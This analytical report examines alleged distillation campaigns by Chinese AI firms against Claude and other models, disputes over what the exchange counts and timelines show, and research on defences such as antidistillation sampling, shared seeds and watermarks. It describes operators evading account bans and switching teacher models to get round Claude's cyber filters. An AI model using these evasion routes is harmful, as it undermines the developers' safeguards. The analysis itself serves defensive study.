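In February 2026 Anthropic said that three companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct over 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. MiniMax and Moonshot mostly wanted examples of coding and tool use. DeepSeek collected examples of reasoning, had Claude grade answers for reinforcement learning, and asked it for versions of politically sensitive answers that would pass Chinese censorship.

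Anthropic based these attributions on network addresses, account data and, in some cases, reports from other companies that had seen the same activity. It traced some DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers and matched account data in the Moonshot case to the public profiles of senior staff. It detected MiniMax's campaign before the company released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a new Claude model during that campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

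On April 23, Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, accused actors based mostly in China of extracting capabilities from American models through proxy accounts, in a memo reported in Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In June, Anthropic told senators and White House officials that operators linked to Alibaba's Qwen lab had made 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between April 22 and June 5. That was more than the three earlier campaigns combined.

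In September the NSA, CISA and FBI said that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The agencies called distillation the core of the companies' strategy, "not merely a supplement".

Days later, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gave much larger figures for some of the same companies and added Xiaomi and SenseTime.

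| Company | Exchanges in Anthropic's February and June disclosures | Exchanges in its September report |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 28.8 million (April 22 to June 5) | 151 million (May to July) |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million (May to July) |
| MiniMax | 13 million | no count |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million (14 days in July) |
| Z.ai | not named | 3.4 million (17 days in June and July) |
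| Xiaomi | not named | 400,000 (20 days in March and April) |

Alibaba's two periods overlap, so adding its figures would count some exchanges twice. The other periods differ too much in length for a simple ranking of the companies.

Anthropic has not published the underlying logs, and SCSP, an American think tank on technology and national security, describes the February and June counts as allegations that nobody has independently verified. Anthropic also has a commercial interest, since it wants penalties for companies that distil its models and was preparing to sell shares to the public when it accused Alibaba. Still, the attributions are specific and the American agencies reached the same broad conclusion, so most of these companies probably did collect Claude's outputs on a large scale.

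The companies have said little in reply. Alibaba had no comment on the June accusation, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude*. Moonshot's most direct answer was an employee's social media post, which disputed only the claim about Fable 5. Several AI experts objected that distillation isn't theft because a model's output is not copyrighted, which may be legally correct but doesn't address whether the distillation worked.

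### What an exchange count measures

The number of exchanges shows that a company wanted the answers enough to pay for them and to keep replacing banned accounts, but not what it used the answers for. If Alibaba's 151 million exchanges averaged 4,000 output tokens, they would have cost about $15 million at $25 per million tokens, or $1.5 million through a reseller offering 90% off. A company is unlikely to keep spending that much on answers it finds useless.

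Many of the exchanges were not training examples. Anthropic found that Moonshot had forwarded almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude in ten days and returned the answers as Kimi's. Moonshot saved at least some of these exchanges for training, but the requests would have gone to Claude even if it had saved none. Z.ai made over 3 million exchanges in ten days in June, mostly to clean up reasoning text it had already collected. Alibaba used Claude to help build its training systems, and MiniMax used it for ordinary programming. This help may have sped up both companies' research considerably, but it isn't distillation, and making Claude's answers harder to learn from would not have prevented it.

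The counts are also incomplete. The conversation records that SenseTime bought, for example, would not appear as its own traffic. Anthropic can count only the accounts it detected, and it cannot see what the same companies collected from OpenAI or Google.

Even a correct count of training examples means little without a comparison to the amount of text used in training. *Kimi K2* (2025), Moonshot's report on an earlier model, gives 15.5 trillion tokens for the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict ordinary text. At 4,000 tokens each, Moonshot's first 3.4 million exchanges come to 13.6 billion tokens, less than a thousandth of that. They could not have supplied the base model's knowledge, but they are about two-thirds the size of Olmo 3's fine-tuning set. Nathan Lambert says in *How distillation is used today* that such sets have contained on the order of a million prompts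 with good answers. By that standard, most of the companies in the table had access to enough text for a complete fine-tuning set.

Each step of an agent's task is a separate exchange, so if a typical coding task took 30 steps, MiniMax's 13 million exchanges would contain only about 430,000 tasks. That is still far more than the few thousand trajectories that produced the published gains on software repair. But in the terminal experiments, the benefit of extra data diminished quickly, so a company with ten times as many exchanges as another may have gained little from the difference.

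Anthropic says that in its own research, distillation produced significant gains from fewer exchanges than these companies harvested. It gives no figures, but the controlled experiments make the claim plausible. The agencies infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the "critical core" of these companies' development. That doesn't follow, because a company can run a large, sophisticated campaign to get data that is useful but not essential, particularly when the data is cheap.

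### DeepSeek's models and the agencies' list

The dates in the agencies' account of DeepSeek are inconsistent. The agencies say the company distilled twelve American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. But DeepSeek released the original V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, before most of the twelve existed, though it later released updates under the same or similar names.

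| DeepSeek release | Models on the agencies' list that had come out since the previous row |
|---|---|
| V3 (December 2024) and R1 (January 2025) | GPT-4, GPT-4o |
| V3 update (March 2025) | Claude 3.7 |
| R1 update (May 2025) | Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews, Claude Sonnet 4 |
| V3.1 (August 2025) | Grok 4, Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 |
| V3.2 (December 2025) | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |

The table leaves out two entries, "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano", because OpenAI never released models with exactly those names. They could be small versions of GPT-4o or GPT-4.1.

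Later versions therefore explain most of the list. If "R1 and V3" means the two model families, including V3.1 and V3.2, every teacher model listed came out before at least one student model that could have learned from it. But by the agencies' own dates, the campaign ended in mid-2025, before the release of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 in August and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at the end of September. The agencies may have combined a list of models that DeepSeek queried over a longer period with a separate finding about R1. They were similarly imprecise about MiniMax, linking its M2 model, released in October 2025, to Gemini 3 Pro, which came out in November. Updates to M2 could explain that too.

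Reading the list this way makes the accusation more credible but less important. The original R1 convinced many people that China had nearly caught up. Of the teachers on the list, only GPT-4, GPT-4o and perhaps a small related model could have contributed to it, and none of them produces the long reasoning traces R1 became known for. OpenAI's o1 did reason that way, but it isn't on the list, and OpenAI hid its traces. Most of the skills the agencies say DeepSeek extracted are also ordinary for an assistant, such as legal work, creative writing and coaching, although they include writing from step-by-step drafts.

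In DeepSeek's published recipe, another company's model could have played only a limited part. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning, summarises the recipe as four stages. DeepSeek fine-tuned the base model on a small set of long worked solutions, then applied large-scale reinforcement learning. It fine-tuned again on the resulting model's own best outputs and finished with more reinforcement learning. An American model could have written some of the worked solutions or graded answers later. The base model was also trained on a great deal of web text, some of it presumably written by ChatGPT. But in the two largest steps after pretraining, the model learned from its own attempts. This is DeepSeek's own account, and a company that had relied on forbidden data would have reason to leave it out.

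The agencies also argue that DeepSeek's best-known figure, the $5.6 million it gave as the cost of training V3, is misleading because it excludes the cost of data obtained through distillation. Stan (2026), in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, called this the sharpest point in their advisory. At API prices, the data would have cost little. Five billion tokens at $25 per million cost $125,000, and it would take 224 billion tokens to add another $5.6 million. The objection makes more sense if the agencies mean the cost of developing the teacher models, which American companies had already paid. On that reading, R1 and V3 were cheap partly because DeepSeek did not have to pay for everything that went into them. The amount it saved depends on how much the distilled data contributed, which the agencies did not measure.

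### Did Kimi K3 learn from Fable 5?

*Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (Chow, 2026) reports that Kratsios accused Moonshot on July 22 of large-scale distillation of Claude Fable 5. In September the three agencies repeated that Moonshot had extracted "significant Claude Fable 5 data" to train Kimi K3. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, had already mocked the idea, saying that Fable went public on July 1 and K3 launched on July 15, so Moonshot would have had to train a new frontier model in 15 days.

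Xian left out Fable 5's first release. The model was public from June 9 to June 12, when Anthropic disabled it to comply with the export-control order, and it returned on July 1. K3 launched on July 16, a day later than Xian said. Moonshot could therefore have used Fable 5 for about three days in June, five weeks before the launch, and for 15 days in July.

That was enough time to collect a useful dataset. Moonshot collected 23 million exchanges between May and July, an average of 250,000 a day. At that rate, it could have gathered 750,000 in the June window, close to the 800,000 samples DeepSeek used to distil R1 into smaller models. MiniMax's quick switch to a new Claude model shows that a company with existing accounts can start almost at once.

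Training on the data in time would have been much harder. According to a set of notes on K3's technical report, *Kimi K3*, Moonshot first trained the base model on ordinary data, in four steps that increased the length of text it could handle, and then fine-tuned it on example answers. Next it used reinforcement learning to produce nine expert versions for different subjects and levels of reasoning effort. Finally it combined the experts into one model through on-policy distillation.

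Fable 5 cannot have contributed meaningfully to the first stage, because a model with 2.8 trillion parameters takes far longer than five weeks to train from scratch. Moonshot's launch announcement, *Kimi K3: Open Frontier Intelligence* (2026), says that late in K3's development, an early version of the model did most of the team's work on optimising chip code. So K3 was probably good at programming by the time Fable 5 came out, or soon afterwards.

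Outside answers usually help most in the main fine-tuning stage, but everything after that stage, including reinforcement learning for all nine experts, would have had to fit into the 34 days between June 12 and the launch. This may still have been possible, because Moonshot could have added Fable 5's answers for only one expert or repeated a stage it had already finished. The last stage relies on the teachers' token probabilities, which Moonshot had for its own experts but not for Fable 5.

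A late round of fine-tuning would fit most easily into the time available. In early July, Moonshot could have trained the nearly finished model on a modest set of Fable's answers or had Fable grade K3's attempts. Lambert doubts that anyone could afford to use Fable as a grader throughout reinforcement learning and thinks the gain would be small anyway. He concludes that Fable 5, as a teacher, "likely had no impact" on K3. Moonshot also had eleven days between K3's launch and July 27, the date by which it had promised to publish the weights, but it would have had little reason to change the model substantially after publishing its benchmark scores.

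A simpler explanation for some of the traffic is that Moonshot was testing Fable 5 to compare it with K3. Moonshot's announcement compares the two models on many tests, and according to its notes, Moonshot ran several of the Fable evaluations itself. On one long programming test, requests to Fable triggered its fallback to a weaker model in 35% of tasks. An investigator who found Moonshot sending thousands of difficult programming problems to Fable in July could have been looking at these tests. Moonshot could also have trained on the saved answers, but the tests would produce the same traffic whether or not it did.

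Anthropic's September report does not support the claim about Fable 5. It describes the campaigns since February as attacks on Opus-class models and says that most of the requests Moonshot forwarded in the ten-day sample went to Opus. It mentions Fable in only one distillation case, an attempt by Z.ai. Anthropic could see every request to Fable and had an interest in reporting large-scale copying of its best public model, so its failure to mention any by Moonshot is evidence against the claim. The agencies may have unpublished evidence, but on the public record, Fable 5 was at most a late and minor influence on K3.

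The broader claim that Moonshot distilled Claude into K3 has much stronger support. Moonshot had collected millions of exchanges with earlier Claude models by February, five months before K3's launch, and Anthropic says Moonshot built a system to extract Claude's reasoning from saved exchanges for training. The data would have been available in time for the main fine-tuning. Fable 5's answers could also have helped later models. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out in October, more than three months after Fable's return, so the timing doesn't rule out that it was trained partly on Fable's answers.

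### A distillation campaign aimed at hacking

Z.ai's campaign before the release of GLM-5.3 is the closest known case to what capability gating tries to prevent. According to Anthropic, Z.ai's researchers turned public databases of software flaws into hacking challenges and tried to collect Fable 5's solutions. Fable's cyber filters spoiled enough of the answers that the researchers gave up and switched to two other models. These were another American company's leading model and the older Claude Opus 4.6, which mainly graded the other model's answers. Anthropic says the researchers chose these models because they thought the safeguards were weaker.

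The filters thus protected Fable's hacking skill, but Z.ai used another company's model as a teacher instead. It is unknown how much of GLM-5.3's hacking ability came from the campaign, since Z.ai also used reinforcement learning on security tasks. Anthropic's account makes its own filters look good and identifies the competitor with weaker ones only indirectly, so the competitor's account would be useful. If Anthropic's account is accurate, one developer's restriction is less effective when another developer sells a similar skill with weaker filters.

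Anthropic has seen no attempts to distil Mythos Preview or Mythos 5. As far as anyone outside these companies knows, Chinese developers have approached the restricted models' abilities without distilling those models.

### Main cause or one factor among several

In November, Reuters published a review of more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. AsiaOne reported that the documents show distillation from American models spreading from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use. An Alibaba paper from April 2025 describes using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese. Its researchers scored and refined this material, then trained small versions of Qwen on it. A paper by researchers at Meituan, a food-delivery company, and Shanghai Jiao Tong University followed in February 2026.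 They had GPT-4o write plans for teams of AI agents, then trained a smaller model on those plans to organise such work.

These papers openly describe the practice and establish that it is common. They are weaker evidence about the best Chinese models, because the student models were mostly small or specialised and GPT-4o was an old teacher by 2026. The government documents encourage distillation to make AI cheaper for manufacturers, which usually means compressing a large model into a small one. They do not tell companies to distil American models.

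Reuters's sources also disagreed about the cause of China's progress. A US official familiar with talks in Chengdu in July said Washington believes industrial-scale distillation is the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations called it one factor, alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. At the talks, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting on intellectual-property theft, but made no concrete commitments. None of these people offered a measurement of distillation's effect. The US official's government was accusing the companies, and the two people familiar with the companies' operations may have had ties to them.

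The timing of China's progress does not closely match that of the alleged distillation campaigns. SCSP charts the gap between the best American and Chinese models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines more than 50 tests. The gap was roughly 26 points in September 2023, three in January 2025 and nine in November 2025. Most of the narrowing therefore came before or just after the earliest campaigns that the agencies describe. The gap then grew during 2025, when the agencies say more companies were distilling. In a later comparison, Fable 5 scored 163 and Kimi K3 scored 158, a difference of five points.

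Distillation may still have helped. Chinese developers may have trained on ChatGPT's answers in 2023 and 2024 without anyone counting the exchanges, and the gap in late 2025 might have been even wider without Claude's answers. American companies were also improving quickly that year. SCSP favours stronger action against distillation, but it warns that "Convergence does not establish causation" and recognises genuine Chinese engineering gains. Scores alone can't show how much distillation and engineering each contributed.

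Kimi K3 provides some evidence for the engineering explanation. Moonshot estimates that changes to the model's architecture, data and training methods made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient as Kimi K2 at turning computation into ability. The company published the design along with the weights, so other researchers can test that estimate. K3 is also one of the largest models anyone has released openly, and distillation does not provide a model's architecture or the computers needed to train it.

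K3 also scores higher than some of its probable teachers. codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier* reports scores from the independent tester Artificial Analysis on an index of general ability: 57.1 for K3, 55.7 for Claude Opus 4.8 and 59.9 for Fable 5. A student model can beat its teacher, particularly if it learns from several, but copying a weaker model's answers probably doesn't explain all of K3's ability. K3's 1.4-point lead over Opus is small, though, and one index may not capture what K3 learned from Opus.

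Moonshot's earlier record fits either explanation. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* notes that Kimi K2.5 and K2.6 each became the leading open-weight model. Good researchers would make steady progress like this, and so would a company that fine-tuned each version on a newer Claude. The agencies date Moonshot's campaign to at least mid-2025, about when K2 came out, so the timing does little to distinguish the two explanations.

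Some Chinese models introduce themselves as Claude. Lambert attributes this to fine-tuning on Claude's text, which teaches a model recurring phrases along with the reasoning. This is reasonable evidence that a model has learned from Claude's outputs, directly or through text on the web. But it doesn't show how much of the model's ability came from those outputs, because a few thousand examples could teach the phrase.

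Lambert thinks distillation matters most when a developer enters a new subject. The developer can use a stronger model's worked solutions as its first fine-tuning set, but then has to generate and filter its own data and do extensive reinforcement learning. He argues that distillation's share of the final performance has fallen as reinforcement learning has grown. He also reports that open projects have struggled to use the strongest models as teachers and have often done better with smaller ones. Some of those teachers are open-weight, so a Chinese company that lost access to Claude might still have a suitable teacher. Lambert has a stake in the argument because he builds open models, but it is consistent with the experiments in which DeepSeek-V3.2 taught a student better than Claude Opus 4.6 did.

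Distillation probably saved these companies time and money, especially in coding and tool use, where they collected the most data. It is unlikely to be the main reason their best models came close to the American ones. It cannot explain the original R1's reasoning or K3's base model, and the strongest teacher model named in the K3 accusation became available too late. It is still quite possible that Claude's reasoning traces contributed substantially to K3's fine-tuning.

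### What evidence would settle it

The best test would be to train a model twice from the same base, once with the teacher's data and once without, with everything else the same. Moonshot ran a similar comparison on Kimi K3.1 Pro, with and without security data. Repeating it with all text written by Claude removed, rather than the security data, would measure Claude's contribution directly. Only Moonshot has the data, and it has little reason to publish a result that might confirm the accusations.

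Even this test can give two different answers. Suppose a company's old model scores 40 and its new one scores 60. Suppose also that distillation alone would have raised the old model's score to 48, and better reinforcement learning alone would have raised it to 55. Adding distillation to the old method gains 8 points, or 40% of the 20-point improvement. Removing it from the new method loses only 5 points, or 25%, because reinforcement learning would have produced some of the same improvement. The official and the two people Reuters interviewed could therefore agree on every number and still disagree about how important distillation was.

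A comparison of final scores can also miss the time distillation saved. Without a teacher, the company in the example might still have reached a score of 60 by running more reinforcement learning, but six months later. Distillation would then have saved six months without raising the eventual score. That time saved is the relevant measure for a restriction on access. To measure it, the company would have to keep training the version without the teacher's data until it caught up, and record the extra time and computation.

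Dated records could resolve disputes such as the one about Fable 5. Moonshot could show when it finalized K3's fine-tuning data and how the model scored at each later stage. Anthropic could publish how many Fable exchanges before July 16 it attributes to Moonshot, with their dates and the kinds of task. If K3's scores had hardly changed after June 9, Fable could not have contributed much. A jump in scores after Moonshot added a set of Fable's answers would be strong evidence for the agencies' claim.

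Outsiders can run a weaker version of the training experiment. They could take an open-weight base model from before an alleged distillation campaign, fine-tune it on different amounts of Claude's text, and see how close it comes to the accused company's next release. A large gain from a realistic amount of text would show that distillation could have produced the improvement, though the company might still have used another method. If the gain were small, the company must have had better data than the experimenters or produced much of the improvement itself.

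A lasting loss of access would be another test. If one company could no longer collect Claude's answers while similar companies still could, and its progress slowed in the skills those answers covered, that would suggest it had depended on Claude. Anthropic's bans have not yet produced such a case. When Anthropic closed Alibaba's first pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool.

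## Can outputs be made harder to learn from?

Closing accounts has not kept Claude's answers from companies that can open new accounts. A developer can also try to change the answers so that a student model learns less from them. This is hard because a correct, well-explained answer helps a student model for much the same reasons that it helps a customer. A useful defence has to reduce what the student learns much more than it reduces the answers' usefulness to honest customers, and few published defences do.

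### Hiding the reasoning

The most common defence is to withhold the reasoning trace. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google return the full answer but only a summary of the reasoning. The answers are no less accurate, though customers can't check exactly how the model reached them.

Summaries protect less than they seem to if the student gets further training. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* compares students trained on full traces with students trained using only the information in summaries and final answers. In one experiment, a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters taught a Llama model with 3 billion. The student with less information did worse immediately after distillation, but the gap essentially disappeared once both students were trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. The results were similar with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini as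 teachers. A student apparently needs only a rough idea of how to solve harder problems, because reinforcement learning then makes it reliable.

These student models were small and all the tasks were mathematical, so the result may not carry over to long hacking tasks. On long tasks, Kopiczko and colleagues' students learned less without the summaries but still improved a great deal, even with no reinforcement learning.

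### Rewriting, corrupting and shortening answers

A developer can also alter the finished text. Jiang (2026), in *DistillGuard*, tested nine ways of doing this. The teacher, Qwen3-14B, answered 10,000 prompts (3,000 on mathematics, 3,000 on programming and 4,000 open-ended requests). Jiang altered the same answers each way and trained a fresh copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on each version.

In three versions, another model paraphrased the answers with increasing freedom. In three more, Jiang replaced 5%, 15% or 30% of the answers with plausible wrong ones. Jiang also removed the working from one version, leaving only the final answers, and cut off every response in two others after 512 or 1,024 tokens. To measure what honest customers would lose, Jiang scored the teacher under each defence as well. The table gives the percentage of problems solved under the strongest version of each defence.

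| Defence | Student, mathematics | Student, programming | Teacher as customers see it, mathematics | Teacher as customers see it, programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8 | 91.5 | 78.4 | 98.8 |
| Paraphrasing | 69.4 | 90.2 | 72.2 | 87.2 |
| 30% wrong answers | 66.6 | 93.9 | 60.0 | 97.6 |
| Working removed | 31.4 | 93.9 | 12.6 | 91.5 |
| Cut off at 512 tokens | 64.4 | 93.3 | 68.2 | 98.8 |

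Removing the working was the only change that much reduced the student's performance, and it did so only in mathematics. Programming may have been unaffected because finished code already shows how to solve the problem. The student learned about as well from paraphrased answers as from the originals, but customers got worse code because the paraphrasing model introduced errors. Replacing 30% of the answers lowered mathematics scores by 18 points for customers and by about one point for the student. It also lowered the student's conversation score from 8.20 to 7.63 out of 10. The apparent gains in programming amount to three or four problems out of 164 and probably mean nothing.

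The experiment may make the defences look weaker than they are. Jiang compared each student with one trained on unaltered answers, not with the same model before training, so the scores don't show how much a student learns from unaltered answers. The student was already a capable model from a related family, and if it had little to gain from those answers, the defences had little learning to prevent.

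Removing the working from a finished response shouldn't change whether its final answer is right, yet the teacher's mathematics score fell from 78.4% to 12.6%. Perhaps the removal often deleted or garbled the answer too, or the scoring program no longer recognised it. If many answers were damaged, the student's fall to 31.4% overstates the benefit of hiding the reasoning. Developers who hide the trace but return the complete answer don't reduce accuracy for customers in this way.

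Rewriting can harm a student more when the developer chooses the changes to cause harm. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) reports that rewritten traces reduced a student's score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, to about 10%, which is close to random guessing. A version that replaced only 30 tokens in each trace had a much smaller effect. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) describes a method that changes only a few influential parts of a trace, so that a distiller is less likely to notice. The developer has to estimate which changes will harm a student model it has never seen.

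### Antidistillation sampling

*Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem with a proxy student, a small model that stands in for the unknown one. The method changes the teacher's token probabilities to favour tokens that would make the proxy worse if it were trained on them.

Let θ be the proxy's parameters and ℓ(θ) its loss on a set of test problems, where a higher loss means worse performance. Suppose the proxy trained on one more token, v. A small training step would change its parameters to θ + η∇log p(v; θ), where p(v; θ) is the probability the proxy gives to v at that point in the text and η is the size of the step. The harm done by learning v is then

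Δ(v) = ℓ(θ + η∇log p(v; θ)) − ℓ(θ)

Calculating this directly would take a separate training step and a full test for every token in the vocabulary, each time the teacher wrote a word. Savani and colleagues use a shortcut. For small steps, Δ(v)/η approaches the product ∇ℓ(θ) · ∇log p(v; θ). The same product gives the rate at which log p(v) changes when the parameters move in the direction g = ∇ℓ(θ), which is the direction that increases the loss fastest. The developer therefore calculates g once and saves a second copy of the proxy with parameters θ + εg, where ε is a small number. This copy is slightly worse at the test problems. At each point in the text, the harm score is

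Δ̂(v) = [log p(v; θ + εg) − log p(v; θ)] / ε

A token gets a high score if the worsened copy favours it more than the original proxy does. Running each copy once gives scores for the whole vocabulary. The teacher then draws its next token with probability proportional to

exp[log p_T(v) / τ + λΔ̂(v)]

where p_T is the teacher's own probability, τ is the temperature, which controls how random the choice is, and λ sets the strength of the defence. With λ at zero, this is ordinary sampling.

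In the shop example, the teacher gave 70% to "rose", 25% to "increased" and 5% to "fell". If τ is 1 and λΔ̂ is 1 for both "increased" and "fell" and 0 for "rose", the probabilities become 46%, 45% and 9%. Choosing "increased" more often does not hurt the customer, but the wrong word, "fell", also becomes almost twice as likely. A higher λ would harm the student more and produce more such errors.

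Savani and colleagues tested the defence with a 7-billion-parameter teacher, a Qwen proxy and a Llama student, so it had to work on a different kind of model from the one it was designed around. Training on the teacher's traces left the student worse than before, even though the teacher still solved 70% of the mathematics problems. Raising the temperature had the same effect only when the teacher's accuracy fell to about 20%.

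The teacher's 70% score overstated how usable its answers were. In one sample from about that level, the model answered a question about a painter's sales by repeating the word "fiber" and saying it could not help with sales calculations. It then worked out the right total, so the answer counted as correct. At a weaker setting of the defence, where the teacher scored 82%, a sample answer read almost normally apart from an odd ending. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) argues that tests of a defence should also measure whether traces remain fluent and usable.

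Further training can also undo the damage. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* tested three strengths of the method, which cut the teacher's score by 10%, 30% and 86% of its normal level. After reinforcement learning, students from the two milder settings almost matched one trained on ordinary traces. They also beat a model trained with reinforcement learning but no teacher, so even the altered traces had helped them. Only the strongest setting did lasting harm to students, but it also left the teacher of little use to anyone.

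### How the assumed attacker changes the result

Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, argue that a defence can only be judged against a specified attacker. They describe the attacker by its query budget, data budget and interface. The query budget is the number of requests the attacker can make, and the data budget is the number of different questions it has. The interface covers what customers can send and see, such as whether the developer returns token probabilities. Most earlier tests assumed that the attacker asks each question once and trains on whatever answer it gets.

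Libon and colleagues retested antidistillation sampling with the original models and 5,231 arithmetic questions. They used five strengths of the defence, and the teacher still solved at least 70% of the problems at each one.

| Assumed attacker | Effect of the defence on the student |
|---|---|
| One request per question, answers used as they arrive | Large loss; at the stronger settings, worse than no distillation |
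| The same number of requests, with some cleaning of the text | Student better than with no distillation at every setting |
| At least twice as many requests | Almost no loss at the three weakest settings |
| Up to four times as many requests and a more permissive interface | Almost no loss at any setting |

The more permissive interface lets customers write the start of the model's response, which added about five points to the student's accuracy. DeepSeek's API allows this, but Anthropic removed the option starting with Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. The same defence could therefore work better at one company than at another.

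It is reasonable to assume an attacker can make extra requests, because honest customers also ask again when an answer is wrong. If every attempt had an independent 70% chance of success, a customer would need 1/0.7, or about 1.4, attempts per question on average. The real average would be higher, since some questions are harder than others. Libon and colleagues suggest allowing the attacker at least as many requests as an honest customer would need. With that many requests, the student recovered almost fully at the stronger settings. A defence that spoils answers more also makes honest customers send more requests, so it is harder to set a request limit that stops only distillers.

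### Giving many accounts the same randomness

*Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (Diao, Gai and colleagues, 2026) proposes a defence that leaves the quality of each answer unchanged. A model chooses among possible tokens using random numbers generated from a starting value called a seed, which is normally new for every request. In the proposed method, the developer sorts questions into groups by meaning and counts how many questions each account has asked in each group. The group and the count together determine the seed.

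A customer with one account never gets the same seed twice, so their answers are as good and as varied as before. But all accounts get the same seed for their first question in a given group, so a distiller who spreads similar questions over many accounts collects many similar answers.

In the simplest case, where the question doesn't matter, K accounts making T requests each together collect only T different answers instead of KT. A standard upper bound on the gap between a student's error on new data and on its training data then shrinks in proportion to 1/√T instead of 1/√(KT). With 50 accounts, the bound is about seven times higher (√50), but this doesn't predict that a real student will do seven times worse.

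The measured effects on language models were smaller. A large Qwen model answered ten wordings of each question, and wordings in the same group shared a seed 70% of the time. On school arithmetic, a Llama student improved from 43.6% to 73.4% with ordinary sampling, but to 62.7% with shared seeds. Across five combinations of student and test, students trained with shared seeds kept 56% to 81% of the gain from ordinary sampling.

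These conditions favoured the defence, because the distiller asked every question ten times. A company with a million different questions would collect far fewer near-duplicates, and Diao and colleagues acknowledge that the method weakens as questions spread over more groups. The method would also give less varied answers to a research team that sends similar questions from many accounts, so Diao and colleagues recommend offering such users separate access without shared seeds.

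### Altering the probabilities customers can see

Some interfaces return the teacher's scores for possible next tokens along with the text. Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Distillation-Resistant Large Language Models*, try to make these scores less informative. Let X be the text so far, Y the correct next token and Z the teacher's scores. The quantity they want to reduce is the conditional mutual information I(X; Z | Y), which measures how much the scores reveal about the text beyond what the correct token already reveals. In their setting,

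I(X; Z | Y) = I(X; Z) − I(Z; Y)

so the aim is to loosen the connection between the scores and the details of the text while preserving their connection to the correct token.

They do this by multiplying the scores by a matrix M, which they train to minimise

L = L_CE + λ cos(g, g′)

The first term penalises giving the correct token a low probability. The second term compares g and g′, the directions in which the original and altered scores would push a proxy student's parameters. Their cosine is 1 when the directions agree and negative when they conflict, so training M turns the student away from what it would normally learn.

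On a set of competition mathematics problems, the defence lowered the teacher's accuracy from 53.8% to 50.4%. A student with 3 billion parameters reached 44.0% when trained on the altered scores, compared with 50.8% when trained on the originals. But it reached 49.4% when trained on correct solutions without scores, so a distiller with good solutions could ignore the altered scores and lose very little accuracy. A developer could also withhold scores, as many already do, so the method matters mainly where customers need them, perhaps to judge how confident the model is.

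### Marking text to detect its later use

A watermark is a statistical pattern in a model's text that the developer can detect with a secret key. In one common design, the key is used to split the vocabulary in half at each step, and the model slightly favours tokens from one half. According to Diao and colleagues, researchers found in 2024 that a student model trained on watermarked text picks up a trace of the pattern. A test can detect this trace even when only a small part of the training data was watermarked.

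Suppose a suspected student model generates 10,000 tokens, and 5,200 come from the favoured half. Chance alone would give about 5,000, with a standard deviation of 50. The excess of 200 is four standard deviations, and an excess this large would happen by chance about once in 30,000 tests. If the student is an open-weight model, the developer can generate as much text as the test needs.

Watermarks don't stop distillation, and by the time a developer can test an open-weight student, anyone can download it. Watermarks could still help settle disputes such as the one about Kimi K3, where the public evidence is mostly dates and account records. A positive test would show that marked text had entered the training data, but not how much the student had learned from it, and the text could have come from the web or from a customer's saved conversations. Rephrasing tends to weaken watermarks, and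 code is harder to watermark than prose because fewer of its tokens are interchangeable.

### Detecting distillers and altering their answers

A developer can also look for distillation in the pattern of requests. Diao and colleagues describe earlier systems that flag an account when its requests stop resembling ordinary use, or distort the answers it receives once its requests pass a threshold. A distiller can evade these systems by dividing the work among accounts that each look normal. Comparing accounts, as Anthropic does, is more promising, but detecting campaigns while they are under way remains unsolved. Public reports suggest that developers mostly identify them afterward.

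The NSA, CISA and FBI recommended in their September advisory that developers "subtly alter responses for suspected malicious distillation attempts" to make distillation less rewarding. Hsiao (2026) reports in *US security agencies tell AI firms to degrade answers* that the advice concerns requests that a developer is highly confident are malicious, and that developers would not tell users that their answers had been altered. Anthropic seems to have used a related measure already. Libon and colleagues cite leaked source code for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which showed the company's API silently adding descriptions of invented tools to some sessions.

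Distillers are hard to identify with high confidence when they are rare. Suppose one account in 1,000 belongs to a distiller, and a detector flags 95% of distillers' accounts and 1% of honest ones. Among a million accounts, it would flag 950 distillers and 9,990 honest customers, so 91% of the flagged accounts would be honest. If it wrongly flagged only one honest account in 10,000, that share would fall to about 10%.

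A wrongly suspected customer could suffer serious harm without knowing the cause. A programmer might install a faulty patch, or a scientist might publish results from a model that the developer had deliberately made worse. People who share a relay with a distiller would be especially exposed, because the developer sees only the relay's account. If the developer openly refuses or suspends service instead, an honest customer at least knows there is something to appeal.

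The benefit is also doubtful. In Jiang's experiment, replacing 30% of the answers barely affected the student's performance in mathematics or programming. More carefully chosen changes might do more, but the agencies say that distillers check responses for countermeasures. Answers that a program can test, such as code, are easy to check.

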